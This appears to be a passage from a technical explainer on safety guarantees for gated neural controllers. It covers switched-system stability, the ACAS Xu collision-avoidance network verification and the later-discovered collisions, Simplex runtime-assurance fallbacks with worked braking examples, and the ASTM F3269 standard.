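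They prove that some of the guarantee survives if the starting states used in training include all those that occur in the building. The errors from training then have to be multiplied by a factor

κ = rᴺ,

where N is the number of states and r is the largest ratio between how often a starting state occurs in training and in the building, or the reverse. Even if no state is more than 10% over- or under-represented, so that r is 1.1, a room with 400 states gives a κ of about 4 × 10¹⁶. The theorem shows that coverage matters, but it can't give a useful number for a problem like this.

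The bounds are already too loose for single rooms. Delgrange and colleagues measure success on a scale from 0 to 1, with later successes counting for less. According to their formula, the model's prediction can be off by at most

L / (f · (1 − γ)),

where L is the model's error, f is how often runs restart, as a share of all steps, and γ is the discount for each step of delay. The smallest upper bound they report for L is 0.48, and γ is 0.99. Since f is below 1, this allows an error of more than 48 on a scale that ends at 1.

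Composition helped in practice. With nine rooms, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed to learn the task, while the composed controller reached the goal in 55% of runs with one life and 70% with three. In a building with 49 rooms, the same four policies succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, even with seven lives and slightly fewer adversaries per room. Delgrange and colleagues write that the observed values are close to the predictions. In the nine-room test, the discounted values were 0.075 observed and 0.138 predicted with one life, but 0.010 observed and 0.434 predicted with three.

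### Composing controllers for tasks written in logic

In the racing-car study, the track determines what comes next, so the proof has to cover every possible continuation. If a robot can choose its own sequence of subtasks, one sequence that works is enough. In *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) search for such a sequence among already trained controllers.

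The designer describes the task in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of their examples is a delivery drone on a university campus. It has to visit location A and then location B, and must not fly over certain buildings, N, before it has finished. With ◇ for "eventually", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and U for "until", the task is

◇A ∧ ◇B ∧ (¬B U A) ∧ (¬N U B).

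A program translates this formula into an automaton, a diagram of the task's stages. The drone starts in a stage where it has delivered nothing. Reaching A without flying over B or N takes it to the next stage, and reaching B without flying over N completes the task. The formula has become two contracts, each with a region to reach and regions to avoid.

The program then searches possible sequences of controllers, using reachability analysis to check whether each controller completes its stage from every state the drone might be in. Wang and colleagues accept a sequence only if it succeeds with probability one, because they consider lower bounds on the probability of success impractical for safety-critical systems. This avoids the decline in the table above, since 1 multiplied by itself is still 1.

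A guarantee of certainty requires a stronger assumption about the world. The drone may meet gusts of wind, but their strength must never exceed a known limit. If gusts of every strength are possible, even if the strongest are very rare, such a guarantee is usually impossible and the designer has to go back to probabilities. The search can also miss a sequence that would work. Wang and colleagues give conditions under which this can't happen, but this takes more computation.

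### What these proofs assume

All these results depend on a model or a simulator. Wang and colleagues don't need the equations of motion, but they do need a simulator and a limit on the disturbances. They also tested their controllers on ground robots under conditions the simulator had left out, such as slippery floors. Checking the parts separately doesn't reveal a model error that affects every part, such as assuming that a scanner detects shiny walls when it doesn't.

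The proofs also assume that the system can tell when a subtask has ended. Neary and colleagues explicitly assume that some mechanism stops each sub-policy at its exit in one version of their labyrinth, where the robot sees only a small image of its surroundings. In the racing car, exit detectors identify the end of each subtask, and the proof includes their errors. A system that assumes correct stopping without proving it needs separate evidence that its gate recognises the hand-over points, which is difficult to get outside a simulation.

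The induction covers only what people have drawn in the task graph. The racing car's guarantee applies to any sequence of its five segment types, but not to a 60-degree turn, a junction or a corridor that narrows. The gate has no way to report an unknown segment, because it always picks one of the five types. If the car came to a junction, the gate would select one of the two steering networks and the car would drive on without a guarantee.

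Even on a permitted track, something can push the car out of the regions the proof covers. If another car nudges it 10 centimetres sideways just before a turn, it may enter the turn outside the 8-centimetre box. It might still get round safely, because some states outside the box may be safe even though there is no proof for them. But condition 1 no longer applies, and neither does the guarantee for any later segment unless the car gets back into an entry region.

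## Can switching between safe sub-policies be unsafe?

Two sub-policies that are each safe can drive a machine out of control if the gate switches between them at the wrong moments. The standard example comes from the control theorist Michael Branicky. A machine has two variables, x and y, and should settle at the origin, where both are zero. If x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change, the machine moves as follows under sub-policies A and B:

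A: x′ = −x + 10y, y′ = −100x − y

B: x′ = −x + 100y, y′ = −10x − y

### Two stable sub-policies that are unstable together

Under either sub-policy alone, the state spirals clockwise into the origin. For A, this follows from the quantity E_A = 10x² + y², which changes at the rate

20x·x′ + 2y·y′ = 20x(−x + 10y) + 2y(−100x − y) = −20x² − 2y² = −2E_A.

E_A therefore shrinks by a factor of e^(−2t) in time t. The same calculation works for B with E_B = x² + 10y².

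However, A's spiral is about √10 times as tall as it is wide, and B's is about √10 times as wide as it is tall. Suppose the machine starts at (1, 0) under A, so that E_A is 10. When the state reaches the y-axis, x is 0 and E_A is y², so without shrinking, y would be −√10, or about −3.16. The quarter turn takes (π/2)/√1000 ≈ 0.05 time units, during which distances shrink by about 5%, so the state arrives at (0, −3.01). If A stayed in control, the next quarter turn would bring the state back in to (−0.91, 0).

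A thus moves the state outwards in quadrants 2 and 4 and inwards in the other two, while B does the reverse. A gate that uses A in quadrants 2 and 4 and B in quadrants 1 and 3 gets only the outward parts of both spirals:

| Quadrant | Sub-policy | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | (0, −3.01) |
| 3 | B | (−9.05, 0) |
| 2 | A | (0, 27.2) |
| 1 | B | (82, 0) |

The distance from the origin triples with every quarter turn and grows 82-fold in a full turn, which takes 0.2 time units. If the gate makes the opposite choice in each quadrant, the distance shrinks 122-fold per turn.

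Now suppose both sub-policies have the contract "start within 1 of the origin and never go beyond 5". Each meets it when run alone, because it at most roughly triples the starting distance. Under the bad gate, the machine goes beyond 5 before completing half a turn. The contracts don't guarantee safety after this switch, because the gate switches at a distance of 3 and they only cover starts within 1.

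Conversely, Xu and Antsaklis construct switching rules that bring some machines to rest even though every sub-policy is unstable on its own.

### Conditions that make switching safe

E_A is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the machine moves. If engineers can find one such function that falls under every sub-policy, the gate can switch at any time and the machine will still settle. For example, if the numbers 10 and 100 in A were both 10, and those in B were both 20, the spirals would be round and x² + y² would fall under both sub-policies.

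Branicky's pair has no common Lyapunov function. E_A fails because, at (1, 1), it falls at a rate of 22 under A but rises at a rate of 1,958 under B. Every other function fails too. Even if the machine starts very close to the origin, where the function is almost zero, the bad gate can carry it out to a distance of 1, where the function must be larger, so the function has to rise somewhere along the way.

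Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, introduced the method of multiple Lyapunov functions, in which each sub-policy has its own function. In one version, engineers record the value of a sub-policy's function each time the gate selects that sub-policy, and these values must keep falling. In the example, E_A is 10 the first time the gate selects A and 820 the next time, so the gate fails the test. Meng and Fan (2023), in *Hybrid Systems Neural Control with Region-of-Attraction Planner*, point out that these sequences are hard to track when there are many sub-policies.

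Another remedy is a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time. E_A is always at least the squared distance from the origin and at most ten times that. If r(t) is the distance after time t under A, then

r(t)² ≤ E_A(t) = e^(−2t) E_A(0) ≤ 10 e^(−2t) r(0)².

The distance is therefore at most √10·e^(−t) times its starting value, and the same bound holds for B. This factor drops below 1 when t exceeds ½ ln 10, or about 1.15. If the gate always waits a fixed time longer than that before switching, the state is closer to the origin at each switch than at the one before, and the machine settles. That wait is almost six full turns, while the bad gate switches every quarter turn. Shorter waits might also work, since this calculation assumes the worst case each time.

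Even with the wait, the distance can still triple between switches, so engineers have to check that the machine has room for this. A less strict version, average dwell time, allows some quick switches as long as switching is slow on average. Meng and Fan note that this version can't handle systems whose state jumps at a switch, as a walking robot's does when its foot hits the ground.

Meng and Fan allow a switch only when the system will land in the next sub-policy's region of attraction. This region is usually defined as the set of states from which a sub-policy can bring the system to its target, but Meng and Fan include only the states from which the sub-policy gets the system within a small distance ε of the target before the next switch. Under the usual definition, the bad gate in Branicky's example would always satisfy the rule, because either sub-policy can bring the system to the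 origin from any state.

They describe this region with a Lyapunov function V, as the states where V is at most some number c. For a switch to be safe, they require

V(s) ≤ (α/β)c − αKε,

where s is the state in which the next sub-policy would start if the current one had reached its target exactly. The numbers α and β are bounds on the ratio of V to the distance from the target, and K limits how much the switch can magnify the remaining error ε. With α = 1, β = 2, c = 4, K = 3 and ε = 0.1, V(s) may be at most 1.7. The safety margin leaves room for the system to be slightly off target when it switches.

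To meet this condition, a planner adjusts the system's targets before each switch. In one simulation, a car slowed down and steered slightly left before a left turn on ice, and stayed on the road while the other methods failed. For a two-legged robot whose gait was far from the desired one, the planner chose a series of intermediate gaits.

The theorem does not fully cover these trained systems. Meng and Fan use neural networks for the controllers, the Lyapunov functions and the size of each region. They estimate the regions using 1,000 to 10,000 simulated starting states per setting, and acknowledge that the networks may violate the conditions elsewhere. They also assume perfect knowledge of the state and no disturbances.

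Testing many patterns of switches is not a reliable substitute for checking these conditions. Morris (2025), in *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability*, constructs a system with four variables and four sub-policies that settles under every repeating pattern of switches but is not stable under arbitrary switching.

### Rapid switching at a boundary

If the sub-policies on both sides of a boundary push the state back across it, the gate will alternate between them as fast as it can. Engineers call this chattering. Consider two more sub-policies:

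C: x′ = −x + 4y, y′ = −y

D: x′ = −x, y′ = 4x − y

C and D are each stable alone. Under C, for example, y decays towards zero, and then x does too. Suppose x and y are positive, and the gate uses C when y is greater than x and D when y is smaller. At (1, 1), C moves the state with velocity (3, −1), which takes it into D's region. D then moves it with velocity (−1, 3), which takes it back. The average velocity is (1, 1), directly away from the origin, so the state zigzags outwards along the boundary. Its distance from the origin grows by a factor of about 2.7 per time unit.

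A gate that decides more often produces a finer zigzag but doesn't stop the growth. Although this gate is hard, the average motion resembles the motion under a soft gate that blends C and D equally.

Chattering can also wear out a machine even if it stays stable. A thermostat with a single threshold of 20 degrees could turn the heating on and off continually. Thermostats avoid this by using two thresholds, for example turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. This is called hysteresis, which Peet's university lecture *LMI/SOS Tools for the Study of Hybrid Systems* links to dwell time. With either method, the gate may keep using a sub-policy after another has become the better choice. This is dangerous if the machine needs to switch to a fallback controller before it leaves the recoverable set.

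### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The original design stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

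The gate is easy to read. It selects a network based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically. It rounds τ to one of nine values. The selected network then uses the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading, and both speeds to choose the next advisory. That advisory helps determine which network acts a second later.

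Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used the solver of that name to check ten properties of individual networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
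| If the intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all |
| The same, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | 42 | Held for all |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |
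| The network gives one specific advisory in a specific region (four properties) | 1 each | All held |

Katz and colleagues considered the 35 failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. They planned to fix the "weak left" failure by retraining.

These are properties of a single output, often under narrow conditions. For instance, the proof for an approaching intruder covers only distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 960 feet per second for both aircraft. Katz and colleagues leave whether following the advice prevents collisions to future work.

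Bak and Tran (2022) studied that question in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They made assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

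They worked backwards from the collisions instead of simulating forwards from every possible starting state. They divided the unsafe states into about 1.3 million groups. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, then ran the networks to find which of those states would have produced the advisory that led to the collision. It repeated this until no earlier states remained or it reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

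The program found unsafe encounters within a minute, and Bak and Tran confirmed them by running the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second and had already cleared the path of an intruder flying at 1,100. The system commanded a right turn, which took the aircraft back into the intruder's path and caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

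In another encounter, the aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range but was too slow to get away. For four seconds, the system alternated between strong and weak right turns, which looks like chattering. The network used after a weak turn advised a strong one, and the network used after a strong turn advised a weak one, so each advisory made the gate select the other network. Bak and Tran do not identify the alternation as a cause of the collision.

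In a third encounter, the aircraft had been turning weakly left for 86 seconds when the intruder crossed directly behind it. The network's input for the intruder's relative direction jumped from −179 to 179 degrees, although the real direction had changed by less than 2 degrees. The system immediately switched to a strong right turn, and the two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other 16 seconds later. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the angle a likely cause.

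Safety also depended on speed. Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft was limited to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They found an unsafe encounter between 950 and 1,000, in which the aircraft flew at 964 feet per second and the gate used ten different networks in 76 seconds.

Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds among the gate's values of τ, where Bak and Tran list 50. In Bak and Tran's record of the encounter with ten networks, the gate picks the listed value nearest to the actual τ. A gate with the other list would therefore have selected different networks for τ between 31 and 35 and between 51 and 55, which might have changed the result. The discrepancy doesn't affect the other three encounters described here, because the aircraft were at the same altitude and τ was always zero.

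### Why the proofs and the collisions are compatible

None of the ten properties applies at any moment in these four encounters. The four properties that Katz and colleagues checked on many networks apply only when the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and it flew slower than that in every encounter. The other six apply to particular networks and regions that the encounters never involve. The proofs can therefore be correct even though the aircraft collide.

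Proofs for more regions wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. A network can satisfy the requirement to advise a turn and still turn the aircraft into the intruder's path. The properties include no postcondition on where the aircraft must end up, so proofs about one network can't be chained to proofs about the next.

Bak and Tran's results don't show that switching caused the collisions. A single network acting throughout could also have turned too late or reacted badly to the jump in the angle. The encounters are evidence that checking single outputs is not enough for a gated controller, even one with a simple gate. They are weaker evidence about how often the system would fail in real use, because in three of the four the aircraft flew at less than 150 feet per second and the intruder was more than three times as fast.

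### Do jumps at the borders matter in practice?

A gated policy's action can change abruptly at the border between two regions. The HyperCombinator, which uses a hard neural gate over linear sub-policies, usually has such jumps. Wabartha and Pineau write that they haven't found these jumps to be a problem for stability in practice.

They base this on a test with the simulated cheetah. After 100 steps of normal running, they replaced the policy's actions with random ones for 100 steps, then let the policy resume. They did this ten times for each of ten trained policies and measured how much reward each run lost compared with an undisturbed one. Overall, the HyperCombinator lost no more reward than an ordinary network trained with the same algorithm. In the run they show in detail, it returned to its usual cycle of sub-policies.

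The test is good evidence that ordinary border crossings don't ruin this policy. The cheetah crosses borders repeatedly as it runs, so its score would suffer if the crossings regularly threw it off balance. The test also shows that the policy can recover from a fairly long disturbance.

But the test can't rule out rare failures. When Bak and Tran ran random simulations of ACAS Xu with both aircraft at the same altitude, only about one encounter in 88,000 was unsafe. A hundred runs would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of including an unsafe encounter. The cheetah's failures could be more or less common, but a test of this size would probably miss a problem that rare.

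Random actions also don't specifically test the borders. A more direct test would start the robot in two nearly identical states on either side of a border and compare what happens, or search for states where the gate's choices make the motion grow. Wabartha and Pineau tested only one task, and lost reward is an indirect measure of stability.

Removing the jumps wouldn't guarantee stability either. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* describes stable linear systems that join without a jump but can still be unstable together. But frequent switching can be harmless. When the HyperCombinator balances a pole on a cart, it sometimes alternates between two sub-policies, but both weight the same measure of the pole's angle heavily, so they may respond similarly.

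For the cart, engineers could look for a common Lyapunov function, using a model of the cart and the 41 numbers that describe the sub-policies. If they found one, the pole would settle whatever the gate did, and nobody would need to understand the gate's 2.1 million weights. This works only if every sub-policy can balance the pole on its own, but some of the HyperCombinator's sub-policies swing the pole up. The engineers would probably have to limit the proof to states near the top and show that the gate never selects the swing-up sub-policies there.

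## How does a gate decide when to hand over to a safe fallback?

In Simplex, a simple verified controller is ready to take over from a complex one. The gate has to switch to the simple controller while the machine is still in the recoverable set, the states from which that controller can keep the machine safe.

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). Crenshaw describes it more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Engineers also call the approach runtime assurance because the crucial checks happen while the system runs.

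### Looking one control period ahead

Controllers act at fixed intervals. A car's controller might choose an acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and the car keeps that acceleration until the next decision. Because the gate can't intervene in between, the fallback must be able to stop the car both now and at the next decision, whatever the untrusted controller does until then.

Suppose a wall is d metres ahead, the car's speed is v, and the fallback brakes at a rate b. The car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If the untrusted controller can accelerate at a rate of up to a for one period T, the car covers vT + ½aT² metres in that time and reaches a speed of v + aT. The gate may leave the untrusted controller in charge only if

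d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 10 m/s, with brakes that slow the car at 5 m/s², stopping takes 10 metres. If the untrusted controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds before the gate intervenes, the car may travel another 1.015 metres and reach 10.3 m/s, from which it needs 10.609 metres to stop. So the gate has to hand over with about 11.6 metres left. If the controller can accelerate for 0.5 seconds instead, the car may travel 5.375 metres and reach 11.5 m/s, which raises the threshold to about 18.6 metres.

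Now suppose the car is doing 10 m/s with 12 metres left. The gate lets the untrusted controller continue, and in the worst case the car is doing 10.3 m/s at the next decision with 10.985 metres left. Accelerating for another period and then braking to a stop would take 12.3 metres, so the gate switches to braking now, and the car stops 38 centimetres from the wall.

A gate that checked only the current state would cause a crash. With 10.1 metres left at 10 m/s, the car can still stop, so this gate would leave the untrusted controller in charge. After one period of full acceleration, the car would need 10.6 metres to stop but have only 9.1, and it would hit the wall at almost 4 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

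The correct rule makes the recoverable set an invariant of the whole system, which means that if the car can stop in time at one decision, it can also stop in time at the next. The inequality guarantees this when the untrusted controller stays in charge, and when the gate brakes, the car is already braking as the fallback requires. The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except the car's maximum acceleration, so engineers have to prove only the gate and the fallback correct. They can replace or retrain the untrusted controller without repeating the proof.

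For the gate to work, the untrusted controller must not be able to interfere with it, for example by using up the processor's time or overwriting the gate's memory. Nesti and colleagues run the controller and the gate on one computer under a hypervisor, a program that gives each its own processor cores and memory. The gate also needs correct sensor readings and an accurate model of the car.

The gate can wait longer before handing over if it checks the proposed action before the car carries it out. If the untrusted controller proposes to brake gently at 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds, the car needs only 10.6 metres to stop, so the gate can allow this at distances where it would have to block an acceleration.

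### Ways to compute the rule

Most machines, unlike the car, have no simple formula for their recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to work without one.

Engineers can compute part of the recoverable set in advance, often as an ellipsoid, so that the gate only has to check whether a state lies inside it. This check is fast, but a simple shape leaves out many states from which the fallback could recover. A set that must be valid in all conditions is also smaller than most conditions require. If the car's brakes manage only 2.5 m/s² on a wet road, a gate that doesn't measure whether the road is wet has to hand over at 22.2 metres on dry roads too.

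Safety filters use a barrier condition instead. For the car, the condition could be that d − v²/(2b) never drops below zero. In each period, the filter changes the proposed action as little as it can while meeting the condition. With 11 metres left at 10 m/s, a Simplex gate would replace an acceleration of 3 m/s² with full braking. A filter would reduce the acceleration to zero, and the car would coast for one period before it had to brake fully.

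Filters interfere less, but they have to solve an optimisation problem in every period. Jäger and colleagues warn that for some machines it is hard to guarantee a solution in time, and that conflicting constraints or motor limits may leave no solution at all. They add that filters can chatter near the boundary of the safe set.

With online reachability, the gate computes where the machine could go next and whether it could still recover from there. Because the computation uses only current conditions, the gate doesn't have to allow for a wet road on a dry day. But the computation is heavy, and the guarantee is lost if it finishes too late. Over-approximating where the machine could go can also make the gate intervene too early.

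### Programs with their own guards

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, have a program generate the fallback and its recoverable set together, starting from a trained neural network. The designer supplies a template, such as "action = θ₁x + θ₂y", and the method fills in the numbers:

1. It searches for values of θ₁ and θ₂ that imitate the network, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.
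2. It looks for a polynomial E(s) that is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero in every starting state, and never rises from one step to the next. The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form an invariant.
3. If it can't find such a polynomial, it tries again with a smaller set of starting states.
4. It generates another fallback program for any starting states that it hasn't covered yet, and repeats this until none are left.

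For example, an oscillator with position x and velocity y starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The method found the rule 0.39x − 1.41y and an invariant for it, but the invariant didn't contain the starting state (2.249, 2). It then added a second rule, 0.88x − 2.34y, with its own invariant, and together the two invariants covered every starting state.

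The fallback is therefore also a gated policy. Its sub-policies are linear, and their invariants act as the gate. It checks the invariants in order and uses the first sub-policy whose invariant contains the state. Each sub-policy keeps the state inside its own invariant, so the fallback can switch from the second sub-policy to the first but never back, which prevents chattering between them.

During operation, the network proposes an action and the gate predicts the next state. If that state lies inside an invariant, the network's action goes ahead. If not, the fallback acts for that step. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of them, the network never failed and the gate never intervened. These are six of the other eight:

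| System | Failures of the network alone | Interventions | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, network with fallback | Steps to settle, fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
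| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The gate and fallback prevented every failure. Designers still keep the network because the fallback alone took up to three and a half times as long to bring the system to rest (last two columns). Even the 93,703 interventions in the last row are less than 2% of the five million decisions.

The method also makes it faster to adapt to a change. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened CartPole's pole by 15 centimetres, a network trained on the old pole failed three times in 1,000 runs. Generating a new fallback took 239 seconds, while training a network of that size takes at least 1,500 seconds. The new fallback prevented all three failures with eight interventions.

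These tests are weak evidence about real machines, because the simulations use the same kind of equations as the proofs. The tests show that the method can find usable fallbacks and that the gate rarely has to intervene, but they don't show what happens when the model is wrong.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on two real machines with neural controllers. The first was a pendulum that has to stay upright at the end of a rotating arm. Its fallback is a linear controller. The gate computes xᵀPx, a weighted sum of squares and products of the two angles and their rates of change. This sum is 0 when the pendulum is at rest upright, and the gate hands over when it reaches 1, the edge of the estimated recoverable set.

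This gate checks only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead, because a single bad action could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set. They left out this prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they report that the problem never occurred in extensive tests. The ellipsoid probably does leave a good margin, because when they varied the model's parameters by 5% and sampled states on the ellipsoid's edge, they found none from which the fallback would fail.

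Computing time seems the weaker reason. The gate runs every 2 milliseconds, and its calculation and switching logic took at most 0.0035 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements. Nesti and colleagues don't report how long a prediction would take, but the gate may have had time for one.

The gate also hands over to the fallback if the network's output is late. The slowest output took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available, so this could well happen. When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough for the network to lose control, the gate switched to the fallback, which brought the pendulum back under control.

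The other machine was a rover that drives itself along a corridor about two metres wide. Its gate uses distances from a laser scanner to define three zones around the rover. The gate limits the speed to 1.5 m/s if something enters the outer zone and to 1 m/s if something enters the middle zone. If something enters the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person has to confirm before the network can drive again.

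Nesti and colleagues chose the size of the zones by experiment, partly because the rover slides when it brakes. They drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the gate triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's commands, which raised the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The gate slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop.

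The side zones are less convincing. Nesti and colleagues made them smaller so that the rover wouldn't keep stopping in the narrow corridor, and justified this by pointing out that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. But that limit is inside the untrusted controller, which Simplex is supposed to avoid relying on, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover didn't hit a wall in the run they describe, but one run is little evidence that the zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

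### Several fallbacks

Jäger and colleagues give the gate two fallbacks. Their robot is designed for tasks such as delivering parcels and has to stay within a metre of its planned path. Both fallbacks use the same path-following rule, but one aims for a speed of 1 m/s and the other for 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more states, but the faster one usually gets the robot back to the path sooner.

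Each recoverable set depends on how sharply the path bends. Before the robot drives, a program divides the possible bends into narrow ranges and uses reachability analysis to compute a recoverable set for each range. On a laptop, this took about 100 minutes for one fallback. While the robot drives, the gate estimates which bends lie ahead and accepts a state only if it belongs to the recoverable sets for all of them. The limits for sharp bends therefore don't apply on a gently curving path.

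The gate leaves the untrusted controller in control as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted next state. Once a fallback has taken over, the gate may replace it only with a faster one, so the gate can't switch back and forth between fallbacks.

Jäger and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with the same equations as the proof. They reversed the untrusted controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 98 centimetres from the path. Having both fallbacks available gave the untrusted controller slightly more freedom. The robot was 44 centimetres off the path on average when the gate stepped in, compared with 41 with only the slow fallback and 39 with only the fast one.

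The rule failed in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and it did even worse on the real robot. The table shows the robot's largest distance from the path on circular tracks. The gate decides every 0.05 seconds, and the look-ahead is how far ahead it predicts the robot's motion under the untrusted controller.

| Look-ahead | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
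| 1 step | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In theory, the gate needs to look only one step ahead. On the real robot, only a look-ahead of 15 steps (0.75 seconds) kept it within a metre of the path in every configuration. The proof didn't cover effects such as wheel slip and motor delay, and the longer look-ahead compensates for them by making the gate act earlier. Jäger and colleagues found this margin by trial and want to replace it with one they can prove by including these effects in the model.

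Having both fallbacks available was also the least reliable setup at ten steps. The real robot stayed within the limit in all 86 interventions with only one fallback available, but broke it in 3 of 43 with both, when the gate switched directly to the fast fallback. At 15 steps there were no violations in 70 interventions, but if the true failure rate were 4%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none.

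Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 12 steps. The robot stayed within 41 centimetres of the path in all three runs and needed about one short intervention per run, not counting those at the start and end of the track. The gate took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, within the 50 available.

### Handing control back

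If the gate returns control as soon as the machine is back inside the recoverable set, the untrusted controller may drive it straight out again. This happened in Zhu and colleagues' simulation of an eight-car platoon. After a correction, the network often proposed another unsafe action in the next step, which helps explain why the gate intervened 1,080 times although the network alone had failed only 40 times.

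Most designers therefore set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The pendulum's gate hands over when its number reaches 1 but returns control only when the number falls below 0.1. Because the number grows with the square of the distance from the centre, the pendulum must move about two thirds of the way back from the edge. Jäger and colleagues return control only once the robot has reached a small region around the path where they have proved that the fallback is stable. They also tried requiring the robot to go slightly further into this region, but this made no consistent difference.

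Safe switching doesn't guarantee that the machine gets anything done. Suppose the car in the braking example has stopped 38 centimetres from the wall and its untrusted controller still commands it to drive forward. Accelerating from rest for one period and then braking takes only 2.4 centimetres, so the gate allows it. The car then creeps towards the wall in short bursts until it has less than 2.4 centimetres left, so it avoids a crash without ever getting around the wall.

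A cautious gate can intervene unnecessarily even when the untrusted controller works well. Zhu and colleagues found that 26% of the interventions in their oscillator with a filter were unnecessary. They could reduce these interventions by describing the recoverable set with more complicated polynomials, but the gate then took longer to evaluate them. For the self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 cut interventions by only 4%, while the extra computing time rose from 7% to 27%.

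### What the aviation standard asks of the gate

Aviation has a standard for this design, F3269. The standards organisation ASTM developed the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, mainly for drones. It offers a way to get approval for software, including machine learning, that is too complex to certify by the usual methods. The untrusted part can even be a human pilot.

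ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) splits the gate into a safety monitor, which decides which controller should fly the aircraft, and a switch, which carries out the decision. Designers first set the bounds that the aircraft must never cross, then derive an earlier threshold at which the monitor has to act. Crossing a bound counts as a failure of the runtime assurance system, even if the untrusted software caused the crossing.

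Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind the 2021 edition while it was still a draft. They set out two demands that matter most for the gate:

- **Assurance:** The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the level of assurance that the untrusted software's job calls for. If that job requires level A, the strictest, all three must meet level A.
- **Coverage:** Wherever the untrusted software may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Designers have to close any gap with a new monitor or fallback, or keep the aircraft out of that situation.

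For example, if a drone's only fallback is to land on the spot, it has no safe fallback over a lake. Its designers could add a fallback that flies it to the shore, or forbid flights over water.

The threshold also has to allow for delays. In the 2017 edition, ASTM listed the time needed to process the sensor data, make the decision, and start and complete the recovery. Suppose these delays add 0.3 seconds before the car's brakes begin to work, and the car continues at 10.3 m/s until then. The gate then has to act at about 14.7 metres instead of 11.6.

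In 2017, ASTM also asked designers to minimize false alarms, because they make users lose confidence in the system. Repeated interventions during one flight could mean that the untrusted software wasn't working properly, so an overseer can use the gate's log to judge a controller that nobody can read.

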